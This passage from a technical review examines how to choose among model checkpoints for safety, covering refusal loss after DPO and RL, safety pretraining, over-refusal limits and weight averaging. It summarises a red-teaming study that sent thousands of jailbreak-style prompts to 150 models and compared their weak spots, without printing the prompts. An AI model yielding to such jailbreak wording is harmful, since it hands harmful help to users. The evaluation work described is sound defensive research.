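The web branch refuses 1.3 points more than the safety branch after SFT, but the safety branch refuses 7 points more after DPO. With three seeds, the SFT gap could be chance (p = 0.07), and Lu and colleagues treat the two branches as matched. A developer testing after SFT would have judged the branches tied or slightly preferred the web branch, and would have missed the difference that appears after DPO.

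The reversal is clearer in a repeat on Pythia-1B, a model from another family, where the web branch led 84.3% to 79.6% after SFT but trailed 59.0% to 69.1% after DPO.

Comparing the checkpoint that had no extra pretraining with the web branch is the closest the experiment comes to an ordinary choice between neighbouring checkpoints. The two differ only in the web branch's additional 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, about 1% of the training so far, yet the checkpoint without them lost 5.6 points more refusal during DPO. This suggests that two checkpoints saved a short time apart can react differently to the same post-training, at least this early in pretraining.

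It is hard to predict from the content of the last training tokens how often a model will refuse after post-training. After DPO, the safety branch refused significantly more than the two web branches, the norms branch, and the maths branch, but not significantly more than the branch trained on synthetic educational text, which has no obvious connection with refusal. The norms branch's data contained more explicit refusal language than the safety branch's, but this raised its refusal rate only a little.

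To check whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same filtered web text and safety text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three prompt sets, DPO lowered refusal by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 when it came first. Predicting a checkpoint's behaviour therefore requires knowing the order of its training data as well as the contents.

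The safety branch also lost less refusal than the web branch in RL training. When trained on greatest common divisors, the web branch lost 16.9 points and the safety branch lost 6.1, though both learned the task about equally well, with 59.4% and 58.7% of answers correct. On a second arithmetic task, the web branch lost 18.2 points and the safety branch lost 10.5. The researchers don't know what causes the difference. In the one seed they examined, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount, so smaller weight changes don't seem to explain it.

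### How far the result reaches

The effect shrinks as pretraining gets longer. With the same 500 million tokens added after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, the safety branch kept 9.1 points more of its refusal on the full prompt sets than the web branch did. At 504 billion tokens the advantage was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation across seeds of 4.5, and at 4 trillion it was about 0.5 points.

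The likely reason is that 500 million tokens are 1% of the earlier training in the first case and about 0.01% in the last. Shrinking the added text had a similar effect to lengthening the earlier training. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, adding 50 million tokens still made a clear difference, but adding 5 million made almost none.

So a developer choosing between neighbouring checkpoints late in a long run probably needn't worry much about this. Midtraining could matter more, because in Olmo 3 it adds about 1.7% to the earlier training, which is in the range where Lu and colleagues saw an effect. Candidates with different midtraining data may therefore differ in how well their refusals last. No one seems to have tested this at that scale, where the effect may not depend on midtraining's share of training.

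A bigger reservation is that the safety branch kept its unnecessary refusals at least as well as its necessary ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless and borderline prompts that look harmful, refusal fell 13.5 points less in the safety branch than in the web branch. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the difference was only 3.1 points in the same round of tests. The safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on a set of general tests. In the Pythia repeat, over-refusal was the same in both branches, so this side effect isn't inevitable.

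The two branches differed at most weakly when a classifier rated the harm in their answers rather than whether they refused. A developer who ranks by unsafe rate instead of refusal rate may therefore find no real difference between them, possibly because the models are so weak. They score about 25% on MMLU, a four-choice exam, which is no better than guessing, so many of their answers to harmful requests probably contained little usable help. A larger model that stopped refusing could do more harm.

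Lu and colleagues didn't score the six base models for safety before SFT, so their experiment doesn't show whether a test at that point would have identified the safety branch. It does show that pretraining can determine part of the models' final ranking, and that a test after SFT can fail to reveal that part.

### Base models built to be safe

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did test base models directly, and their candidates differed much more because they changed the data for an entire pretraining run. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, rewrote moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the danger, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues and moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harmful content.

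In one test, harmful requests were rewritten as the openings of texts to continue, so that base models would give usable replies. A standard base model with 1.7 billion parameters continued them harmfully 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

Both then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusal training, and the gap almost disappeared, with unsafe rates near zero for all the models. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, later measured the released safety-pretrained model against SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design, and gave exact figures. They also fine-tuned both models for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with nothing harmful in it, and tested them again:

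| Stage | Standard model | Safety-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Maini and colleagues) | 44% | 11% |
| After safety post-training (Shang and colleagues) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| After further maths training (Shang and colleagues) | 14.2% | 0.8% |

The two models rank in the same order at every stage, but one pair is thin evidence that base scores predict later ones. Both models would have seemed safe to a developer who tested them only after safety post-training. They differed greatly on the base test, however, and part of that difference returned after further training. Maini and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models after maths training, where the unsafe rate was 38.8% with standard pretraining and 8.4% with their full set of measures.

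In both this case and the experiment by Lu and colleagues, only the test taken straight after SFT hid the difference between candidates. Refusal training pushes every candidate towards the same high refusal rate, which makes them hard to tell apart. A base score is therefore worth keeping even when the developer plans to choose later, especially if customers will fine-tune the model.

Safety pretraining may reduce capability less than Shang and colleagues suggest. They report that the safety-pretrained model averaged 27.4% on four general tests, against 48.0% for SmolLM2 after the same post-training, and they attribute the gap to safety pretraining. But Maini and colleagues trained their own comparison models and found similar capability with and without the safety measures.

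*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against a large loss of capability from safety pretraining. One of its models, trained only on filtered text with no rewriting or refusal data, scored 21.6% on a common-sense test and 4.9% on GSM8K. In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, the safety-pretrained model scored 21.1% and 5.3% on the same tests, while SmolLM2 scored 45.8% and 31.8%. SmolLM2 is probably more capable for reasons that have little to do with safety data. If so, some of the safety gap between the two released models may also have other causes, though the controlled comparison by Maini and colleagues found a gap in the same direction.

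The base model trained on the cleanest data may not be the safest after post-training, so choosing it without testing is risky. When Maini and colleagues trained only on text with a harm score of zero, the unsafe rate after instruction tuning and maths training rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten harmful pages to the clean text lowered the rate to 33.6%, refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and moral lessons to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

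### Whether the order lasts through three stages

Sam and colleagues came closer than the other pretraining studies to ranking several base models before and after identical post-training. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data. One model had safety data from the start, others had only filtered text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and one had only filtered text throughout. They tested each model as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after further training on GSM8K.

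With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the filtered-only model was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After maths training, the 20% model did best. Choosing it at the base stage would therefore have been a good decision, but choosing the 60% model, which had looked about as good at that stage, might not have been.

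The safest model depended on the method of generating text. Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag. With SafeBeam, the model that had safety data from the start was safest at all three stages. Under either method, the ranking was fairly stable from stage to stage. A developer who tests base models with ordinary sampling but releases the product with a safety filter in the decoder could pick the wrong one and easily blame post-training for the change in ranking.

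The models that started training on safety data earlier also saw more of it in total, so timing wasn't the only difference between them. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data didn't consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. But they appear to have done only one pretraining run for each start time, and two runs can differ by chance.

### The same recipe with another seed

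Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of that luck there is. They used DataDecide, a public collection of base models built from 25 data recipes, where a recipe is a source of text plus a way of filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide has three one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different seed. The researchers put all 75 base models through the same SFT and DPO, including the same refusal examples. They did this twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 finished models.

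They then sent every model 3,212 prompts that put a harmful request inside wording intended to get past refusals. They collected 20 answers to each prompt and recorded the share that weren't refusals. This gave each model a profile of which prompts worked on it and how often. After correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers, the average correlations between the profiles of two models were:

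| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with a different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with a different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

Two finished models made from the same base model have almost the same weak spots, while models made from two runs of the same recipe differ about as much as models trained on different data. Repeating a run with its original seed on different hardware made little difference to this, with a correlation of only 0.844. Tiny rounding differences between processors seem to be enough to change how training turns out.

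The profile was distinctive enough to identify the base model behind a finished model in all 75 cases. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, it did so 98% of the time. This is strong evidence that pretraining has effects that ordinary post-training doesn't remove. The result held for every recipe and for smaller models.

For a safety ranking, how often a model fails to refuse matters more than its pattern of weak spots, and the data recipe had more influence on this overall rate. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%), but the first two add up to 81%, which implies that most of the variation was in place before post-training began.

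That is encouraging for early choice, since it means base models differ in ways that last through post-training. But the post-training seed limits how well any base test can predict the result. If the seed accounts for 19% of the variance, even a perfect measure of each base model's lasting tendencies would have a correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, with the result of one post-training run. Using the formula from the discussion of test noise, that gives an expected tau of about 0.71. Among runs of a single recipe, where the seed accounts for more of the remaining variance, the expected tau is about 0.58.

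Comparing recipes through one model each is also risky. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues picked one finished model from each of two recipes, the models ranked in the opposite order from the recipes' averages 23.4% of the time. The recipes' true averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model typically missed its recipe's average by 3.4 points. Using three pretraining runs per recipe cut that error to 2.0 points. This error matters to someone deciding which data to use in the next pretraining run. Someone choosing a finished base model to release can ignore it, because it doesn't matter whether that model's quality comes from its recipe or a lucky run.

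The judge often missed refusals on these prompts, and an audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Human labels on four of the models still showed that finished models from the same base model were more alike. All the models are small, and separate pretraining runs probably differ more than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues don't report safety scores for the base models before post-training, so the study shows that base models matter but not that a test can identify the good ones.

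The materials for that last step are already public: the 75 base models, the labels for the finished models, and Maini and colleagues' prompts for testing base models. Someone could score the base models and calculate tau against the finished models' rates. If the two rankings were unrelated, tau would have a standard error of about 0.08 with this many models, so the comparison could detect even a fairly weak relationship.

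### When an early choice is worth it

Until someone does that, a developer has to decide without knowing how well base scores predict scores after post-training. The figures from Chang, Kuo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the choice matters. Suppose ten base models vary as much as different runs of one recipe did in their study. The lasting differences between them then have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the post-training seed adds variation with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

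The table shows how much lower the released model's non-refusal rate would be, on average, than that of a model picked at random, assuming the developer can measure finished models accurately. The first column gives the correlation between base scores and the lasting differences, which is unknown.

| Correlation | Post-train only the best-scoring base model | Post-train the best three and release the safest | Post-train all ten and release the safest |
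|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 4.2 points | 5.1 points | 5.3 points |

A developer who post-trains only one base model is relying on base scores to correlate with scores after post-training. A developer who post-trains three relies on this much less. Even if the base scores have no predictive value, choosing the best of three finished models provides more than half the benefit of post-training all ten. If the base scores are moderately predictive, it provides about four fifths.

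An SFT run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost $18,000. At that price, three runs would cost $54,000 and ten would cost $180,000, before any DPO or RL. A large developer can afford that for its final candidates. Choosing before post-training makes most sense for a team that can pay for only one post-training run, or for someone who needs to cut hundreds of checkpoints to a handful.

Choosing on safety before post-training also makes more sense when the gap between checkpoints is large and has a known cause. A base model that continues harmful texts 11% of the time because of its training data is probably a better choice than one that does so 44% of the time. When neighbouring checkpoints differ by only two or three points, capability is a more sensible basis for the early choice, since test noise can produce a gap that small and post-training can easily undo it. The Qwen result in the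 first table shows that even a large gap doesn't guarantee a safer model after post-training, particularly when the candidates come from different model families.

Before cutting the list, the developer should check that the base test generates text the same way the product does. It also helps to keep candidates with different midtraining data, because they are the most likely to react differently to post-training. The developer can test this by putting each remaining candidate through a short version of the planned post-training and measuring how much refusal it loses. When Lu and colleagues ran DPO for about 160 steps on a smaller preference dataset, instead of 469 steps on UltraFeedback, the web branch lost 9.1 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.8. The gap was smaller than after the full run, but the safety branch was already ahead on all three prompt sets.

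Developers have to test for over-refusal after post-training, because a base model's score barely helps predict how many harmless requests the model will decline once it has learned to refuse.

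## Choosing a checkpoint after safety fine-tuning and refusal training

Post-training usually has several stages, each of which produces at least one checkpoint that a developer could release. Developers normally release the last one because later stages tend to make a model more capable. Whether it is also the safest depends on what the later stages trained the model to do and on how many harmless requests the developer is willing to let the model refuse.

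### Safety from stage to stage

Olmo 3 7B is a good case to follow because its developers released a checkpoint from every stage. After pretraining the recipe splits into two branches. The Instruct branch produces an ordinary chat model, and the Think branch produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both branches go through SFT, DPO and RL. Latif and colleagues gave each checkpoint 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the final answers. The unsafe rates, in per cent, were:

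| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT brings nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raises the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL reverses some or all of that increase except in the Instruct branch on AILuminate. The checkpoint after SFT is the safest in three of the four columns.

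Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Latif and colleagues give intervals only for the comparison between the two final checkpoints, but rough 95% intervals for the others follow from the rates and the numbers of prompts:

| Change in unsafe rate (points) | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | +2.3 ± 2.6 | +4.1 ± 2.0 | +3.3 ± 4.1 | +4.4 ± 2.9 |
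| DPO to RL | −1.4 ± 2.8 | +0.9 ± 2.3 | −4.6 ± 4.0 | −2.9 ± 3.0 |
| SFT to RL | +0.9 ± 2.4 | +5.0 ± 2.1 | −1.3 ± 3.7 | +1.5 ± 2.8 |

These intervals treat each pair of tests as separate samples. The checkpoints answered the same prompts, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

The bottom row matters most for deciding whether to release the last checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint is clearly safer than the final one only in the Instruct branch on AILuminate, where the final checkpoint gave about twice as many unsafe answers. In the Think branch, the first and last checkpoints are too close to tell which is safer.

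Results from a second judge support this reading. SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small model fine-tuned on human labels, counts far more answers as fulfilling the request. By its count, the Instruct branch fulfilled 14.2% of requests after SFT, 24.9% after DPO and 24.1% after RL. The figures for the Think branch were 34.9%, 46.3% and 34.6%. The rise during DPO is about 11 points in each branch, well beyond chance, and again only the Instruct branch ends up worse than it was after SFT.

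The choice between branches was much more stable than the choice between stages. Instruct had a lower unsafe rate than Think at all three stages on both benchmarks. At the final stage, the gap was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). A developer who chose the safer branch after SFT would therefore also have had the safer branch at the final stage. Because the branches also differ in their training data and objectives, these results don't show that learning to reason makes a model less safe.

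Safety seems to depend more on what a training stage teaches than on when it happens. Olmo 3 also includes five checkpoints that went from pretraining to RL without SFT or DPO. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after RL on instruction following to 55.7% after RL on general tasks.

Releasing the Instruct SFT checkpoint based on these numbers would be premature. Latif and colleagues didn't report over-refusal for any of the Olmo checkpoints, so the SFT model may have scored well partly by refusing too much. They also tested only one model from each stage, and another RL run could have scored a few points higher or lower.

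### What preference tuning adds

A developer who stops after SFT for a small improvement in the unsafe rate also gives up a lot of capability. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested Tülu 3, another open model with a published recipe. Its SFT checkpoint averaged 57.2 across 11 tests of knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions. Preference tuning with DPO on the original Tülu 3 data raised the average to 63.0 and the maths score from 31.2 to 42.6.

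Geng and colleagues got the same gain with much weaker data. They took the preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, without anyone checking which answer was better. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu average to 63.4, although the model that wrote the preferred answers was only about as capable as the SFT checkpoint. They attribute this to DPO learning from the difference between the two answers, so neither has to be good.

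One of their experiments shows how strongly DPO can amplify a small difference. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each answer. The researchers then trained it on answers with two or three headings:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |
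| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |

SFT made the model's answers more like the examples. DPO exaggerated the difference between the preferred and rejected answers until the model used far more headings than either, and nearly every word it wrote was a heading.

Something similar may explain why DPO raised the unsafe rate in Olmo 3. If the preferred answers in a general dataset tend to be slightly more forthcoming than the rejected ones, DPO could teach the model to be more forthcoming even on harmful requests. This is a guess, but it fits the weaker refusals that Lu and colleagues saw after DPO on general preference data. It also fits the opposite result in *CompassDPO*, where the preference labels marked the safer answer and DPO lowered the unsafe rate of every model. A developer can therefore expect DPO to make a model more or less safe depending on whether the preferred answers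 are safer than the rejected ones, and should test the checkpoints before and after DPO.

### Choosing an epoch of refusal training

Refusal training also produces a series of checkpoints, and the ones that look safest can be nearly useless. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. They had the model write refusals to about 40,000 harmful political requests, used a second model to check that each one was a refusal, and fine-tuned on the result. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the data) for up to 12 epochs.

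The unsafe rate is an average over three sets of general harmful requests. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that the model declined. These prompts contain words or topics that make them sound dangerous. Before training, the unsafe rate was 26.3% and over-refusal was 2.0%. After four epochs of training on refusals alone, the unsafe rate fell to 0.1% and refusals of propaganda requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but over-refusal rose to 74.0%.

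More training didn't fix the over-refusal. At epoch 12, over-refusal averaged 70.0% across two seeds, with an unsafe rate of 0.2%. In five runs that used only refusals, the unsafe rate varied by only about half a percentage point between epochs, so it was of little use for choosing a checkpoint.

The choice of epoch matters much more once the training data includes harmless requests. In some runs, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 of these and penalised the model for drifting from the original model's behaviour on them. Across twelve such runs, the highest and lowest unsafe rates within a run differed by 11 points on average. Later checkpoints tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts and give more unsafe answers, though not steadily in every run. In one run, over-refusal fell from 25.2% at epoch 4 to 13.2% at epoch 12, where the unsafe rate was 18.5%.

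In runs like these, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest unsafe rate will tend to get an early one that refuses too much. The last checkpoint will tend to be more helpful but less safe, so neither is simply better trained.

Results also vary with the training seed. López-Ávila and colleagues trained three of their recipes with two seeds each. At the same epoch, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the unsafe rate and 8.0 points for over-refusal. Two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, but over-refusal was clearly the less stable measure. It is therefore risky to choose an epoch using one seed and reuse it for a new run, and the developer should test the new run's own checkpoints.

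### Setting a limit on over-refusal

One way to choose is to fix the highest acceptable over-refusal rate and take the checkpoint with the lowest unsafe rate among those that meet it. Zbib and colleagues used the mirror image of this rule, with a floor on refusals of harmful prompts. The two-seed averages from López-Ávila and colleagues show how much depends on the limit. They compare three training recipes at epoch 12 rather than three epochs of one run, but the rule works in the same way:

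| Training data | Unsafe rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusals, plus harmless requests that the model answered itself | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| B: refusals, plus harmless requests with answers from another source and harmless political questions | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| C: refusals only | 0.2 | 70.0 |

With a limit of 5%, only A qualifies. With a limit of 10%, B also qualifies and is the better choice because its unsafe rate is lower. With no limit, C is clearly the best choice. The measurements are the same in each case, so the developer's choice depends only on the limit.

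The rule can also allow too much over-refusal for a small drop in the unsafe rate. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% lowers the unsafe rate by 1.5 points but triples over-refusal, and many developers would rather keep A. Developers can instead decide how much extra over-refusal they would accept for a given drop in the unsafe rate. C is then better than A for anyone who would accept more than 3.3 points of extra over-refusal to remove one point of unsafe answers, and A is better otherwise. B never ranks first, though it comes close. Most developers will find a limit easier to state and defend than a ratio, but they should check how much the last few points of allowed over-refusal lower the unsafe rate.

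Chance also strongly affects which checkpoints pass a strict limit. At epoch 4, recipe A's checkpoint refused 13 of the 250 harmless prompts (5.2%), one too many to meet a 5% limit, but a rate near 5% on 250 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the developer would need to see at most six refusals (2.4%). Even the 3.0% rate at epoch 12 is too high to meet that standard, so the developer needs either a larger test or a looser limit.

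XSTest is deliberately full of misleading prompts, so 9% over-refusal there doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary users would meet a refusal. It can also miss the refusals that matter most for a particular product. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote 1,539 harmless political questions, each the counterpart of a request for propaganda on the same subject. They then compared two versions of a model, one of which had trained on similar harmless questions:

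| | Without harmless political questions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate on general requests (%) | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Over-refusal on harmless political questions (%) | 53.0 | 4.6 |
| Refusal of the matching harmful requests (%) | 90.6 | 87.8 |

These two models perform almost identically on the general tests, but one would be unusable as a civics tutor because it declines more than half of the factual questions. The over-refusal limit should therefore apply to harmless requests close to the ones the product has to refuse, as well as to a general set.

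Selection can only find the best of the available checkpoints. López-Ávila and colleagues cite *ThinkSafe*, an earlier recipe for training the same model on refusals of many kinds of harmful request. Its published results on the same benchmarks average 5.6% unsafe answers and 1.2% over-refusal, better than A and B on both measures. C is safer than *ThinkSafe* but refuses far more harmless prompts. The two studies may not have used the same prompts and settings. Still, when every checkpoint in a run fails to meet the limits, changing the training data is likely to help more than searching the epochs again.

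### Fine-tuning for a task

After safety training, companies fine-tune many models for particular tasks. The checkpoint that this fine-tuning changes least is often the safest, but it has also learned the least about the task, so task performance matters when choosing a checkpoint. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety comparisons should start from how well the model does the task.

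Researchers fine-tuned four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four tasks with checkable answers. For each combination of model and task, they tried four training settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, giving 20 candidates per combination. They tested each candidate on 1,840 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to flag harmful answers. They also applied SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning so that they disturb the model's original safety training less.

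For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on school maths (GSM8K) and science questions were as follows, in per cent:

| Checkpoint | Maths accuracy | Harmful after maths | Science accuracy | Harmful after science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9 | 5.1 | 48.1 | 5.1 |
| Most accurate, ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5 | 6.9 | 74.1 | 3.6 |
| Most accurate, SafeLoRA | 67.8 | 3.2 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Safest, SafeLoRA | 49.7 | 2.5 | 67.7 | 3.3 |

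In maths, someone who considered only safety would choose the checkpoint in the last row, which is barely better at the task than the starting model. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is 18 points better at maths than that checkpoint and only 0.7 points more harmful. Part of that 0.7 is probably selection bias, since 2.5% is the lowest of many scores. In science, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is less accurate and more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning.

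Vishnubhotla and colleagues select the checkpoint with the best task accuracy and then report its safety. This applies the same criterion to every method, but the selected checkpoints can still differ in accuracy, and half a point of accuracy can outweigh several points of safety. Setting a minimum accuracy avoids that problem. If the maths product needs at least 65% accuracy, the first two fine-tuned checkpoints in the table both qualify, and the SafeLoRA one has less than half the harmful rate of the other.

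In their runs, harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again, while accuracy kept improving. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the final rate of harmful answers was close to the starting rate, apart from some distorted scores on multiple-choice tasks. Only the smallest model ended up more harmful on average. The cause of the recovery is unclear, but the last checkpoint is a reasonable default when choosing among the epochs of a task run, because it is usually the most accurate and often no less safe than the earlier ones.

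Shang and colleagues saw a standard model become much less safe after one epoch of training on GSM8K. In the runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness tended to be worst after about one epoch, so the standard model might have partly recovered with more training. Shang and colleagues' result is still a fair warning for anyone who stops after one epoch.

Whether a model has recovered can depend on the test. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on another set of harmful prompts. For the smallest Llama model, trained on general instructions, the harmful rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the share of requests it complied with rose. The last checkpoint therefore looks safer than the first by harmful rate but less safe by compliance.

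Safety scores can also be misleading after a model is trained on a task that needs only short answers. Llama Guard marked 48.7% of one Qwen model's answers as unsafe after training on multiple-choice science questions, compared with 27.0% before. But models trained on such tasks often answered harmful requests with a single letter or other nonsense, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and very high values suggest that the answers no longer make sense. Reading a few dozen answers from each shortlisted checkpoint would also reveal this problem.

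Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also followed models through fine-tuning on data without harmful content. Ordinary instruction data had little effect on safety. After 300 training steps, three chat models scored between 1.0 and 1.7 on three sets of harmful requests, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. With other datasets, compliance with harmful requests rose early and then fell back, almost completely in one run and only partly in another. Of the datasets without harmful content, one weakened refusals most, and a content filter flagged none of its examples. A developer therefore has to test the fine-tuned model, because checking the training data isn't enough.

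### What to keep, what to fix and when to retest

A sensible shortlist includes the final checkpoint of each stage, because DPO or RL can make a model more or less safe, as in the Olmo results. For refusal training, it should also include an early, a middle and a late epoch, which are likely to differ in how they balance unsafe answers against over-refusal. For a task run, the later epochs are enough unless the last one fails a limit.

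The developer should write down the limits before seeing any scores, because otherwise it is too easy to pick limits that suit a favourite candidate. The developer usually needs a minimum score on the product's main task, a maximum over-refusal rate on both general and product-specific prompts, and a maximum unsafe rate. The developer then needs a rule for choosing among the candidates that pass. It makes sense to choose the safest if the capability minimum is already demanding, or the most capable if the unsafe limit is strict.

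In the Olmo Instruct branch, the choice of checkpoint depends on the limit set for unsafe responses. If the limit is 5% on AILuminate, only the SFT checkpoint passes. If it is 10%, all three checkpoints pass on their measured rates, and a developer who wants the most capable one will probably release the last.

Any later training, or any change in how the model generates its answers, calls for a new test of every limit. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first, with the same weights. When Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on, the unsafe rate of the final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points across all four model sizes, although the smallest rise could be chance. Temperature mattered less within the normal range. The Olmo Instruct SFT checkpoint's unsafe rate on AILuminate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% up to temperature 1.0, but reached 14.1% at 1.3.

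A close comparison is also worth repeating before anyone acts on it. Latif and colleagues compared several safety-tuned versions of one small reasoning model on 200 harmful prompts, with one answer per prompt. In one round, a version trained with RL was 3.0 points less safe than the original model. In another round with the same recorded settings, it was 5.5 points safer. When they sampled eight answers per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.6.

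If neighbouring checkpoints still look equally good after that, the developer can keep the last one or average their weights, for instance with a moving average during fine-tuning, and run the same tests on the averaged model.

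## Averaging checkpoints instead of picking one

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints takes almost no compute compared with training, and the averaged model needs no more compute to run than a single checkpoint. The averaged model can be safer or less safe than the checkpoints it combines, and averaging can change which of several models is safest.

### Three ways to average

The simplest method takes a weighted mean of checkpoints saved during one run:

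θ_avg = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_kθ_k.

Here θ₁ to θ_k are the checkpoints' weights, and w₁ to w_k are their shares, which add up to 1. In a plain average, each share is 1/k. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, give larger shares to checkpoints with a lower training loss. The loss barely changes late in a run, so simply dividing by it would give nearly equal shares. They therefore also rank the checkpoints by loss, starting from *r* = 0 for the lowest, and make each share proportional to

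p^(q^r) / loss,

with *p* usually below 1 and *q* above 1. If three checkpoints have almost the same loss, *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 2 give them shares of about 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17.

An exponential moving average builds up during training. After each step *t*, the software updates a running average *a* with the newest weights:

a_t = η·a_(t−1) + (1 − η)·θ_t.

The larger η is, the further back the average reaches. At η = 0.999, it covers roughly the last thousand steps.

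The third method, interpolation, mixes a fine-tuned model with a safer one. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tune a chat model for a task and then mix the result with the original chat model:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_chat + λ·θ_task.

At λ = 0 the averaged model is the original chat model, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The aim is to find a λ in between that keeps most of the task skill and most of the refusals.

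### Why an average differs from its members

Small changes to a model's weights have roughly additive effects on its output. If the checkpoints being averaged have similar weights, the averaged model's score for each possible next token is therefore close to the mean of their scores. When every checkpoint scores refusing a request well above complying with it, the averaged model will too, so averaging keeps behaviour that all the checkpoints share.

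The unsafe rate doesn't average in the same way, because it only counts which side of the line each answer falls on. In this invented example, each number is the score for refusing minus the score for complying, so a model refuses when the number is positive:

| Harmful request | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

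A and B each help with one of the three requests, but their average refuses all three. If A scored +1 and −3 on the first two requests and B scored −3 and +1, each would still help with one, but their average would help with two. Averaging two checkpoints that each have an unsafe rate of 33% can therefore produce a model with a rate of 0% or 67%.

This reasoning fails when the models are far apart. If *d* is the distance between two models in weight space and *c* measures how sharply a score curves along the line between them, the score at the midpoint differs from the mean of the two ends by about *cd*²/8. Doubling the distance quadruples this difference. Checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model are often close enough for averaging to work. Models pretrained separately usually aren't, and they can also store the same skill in different neurons, so that averaging combines unrelated weights.

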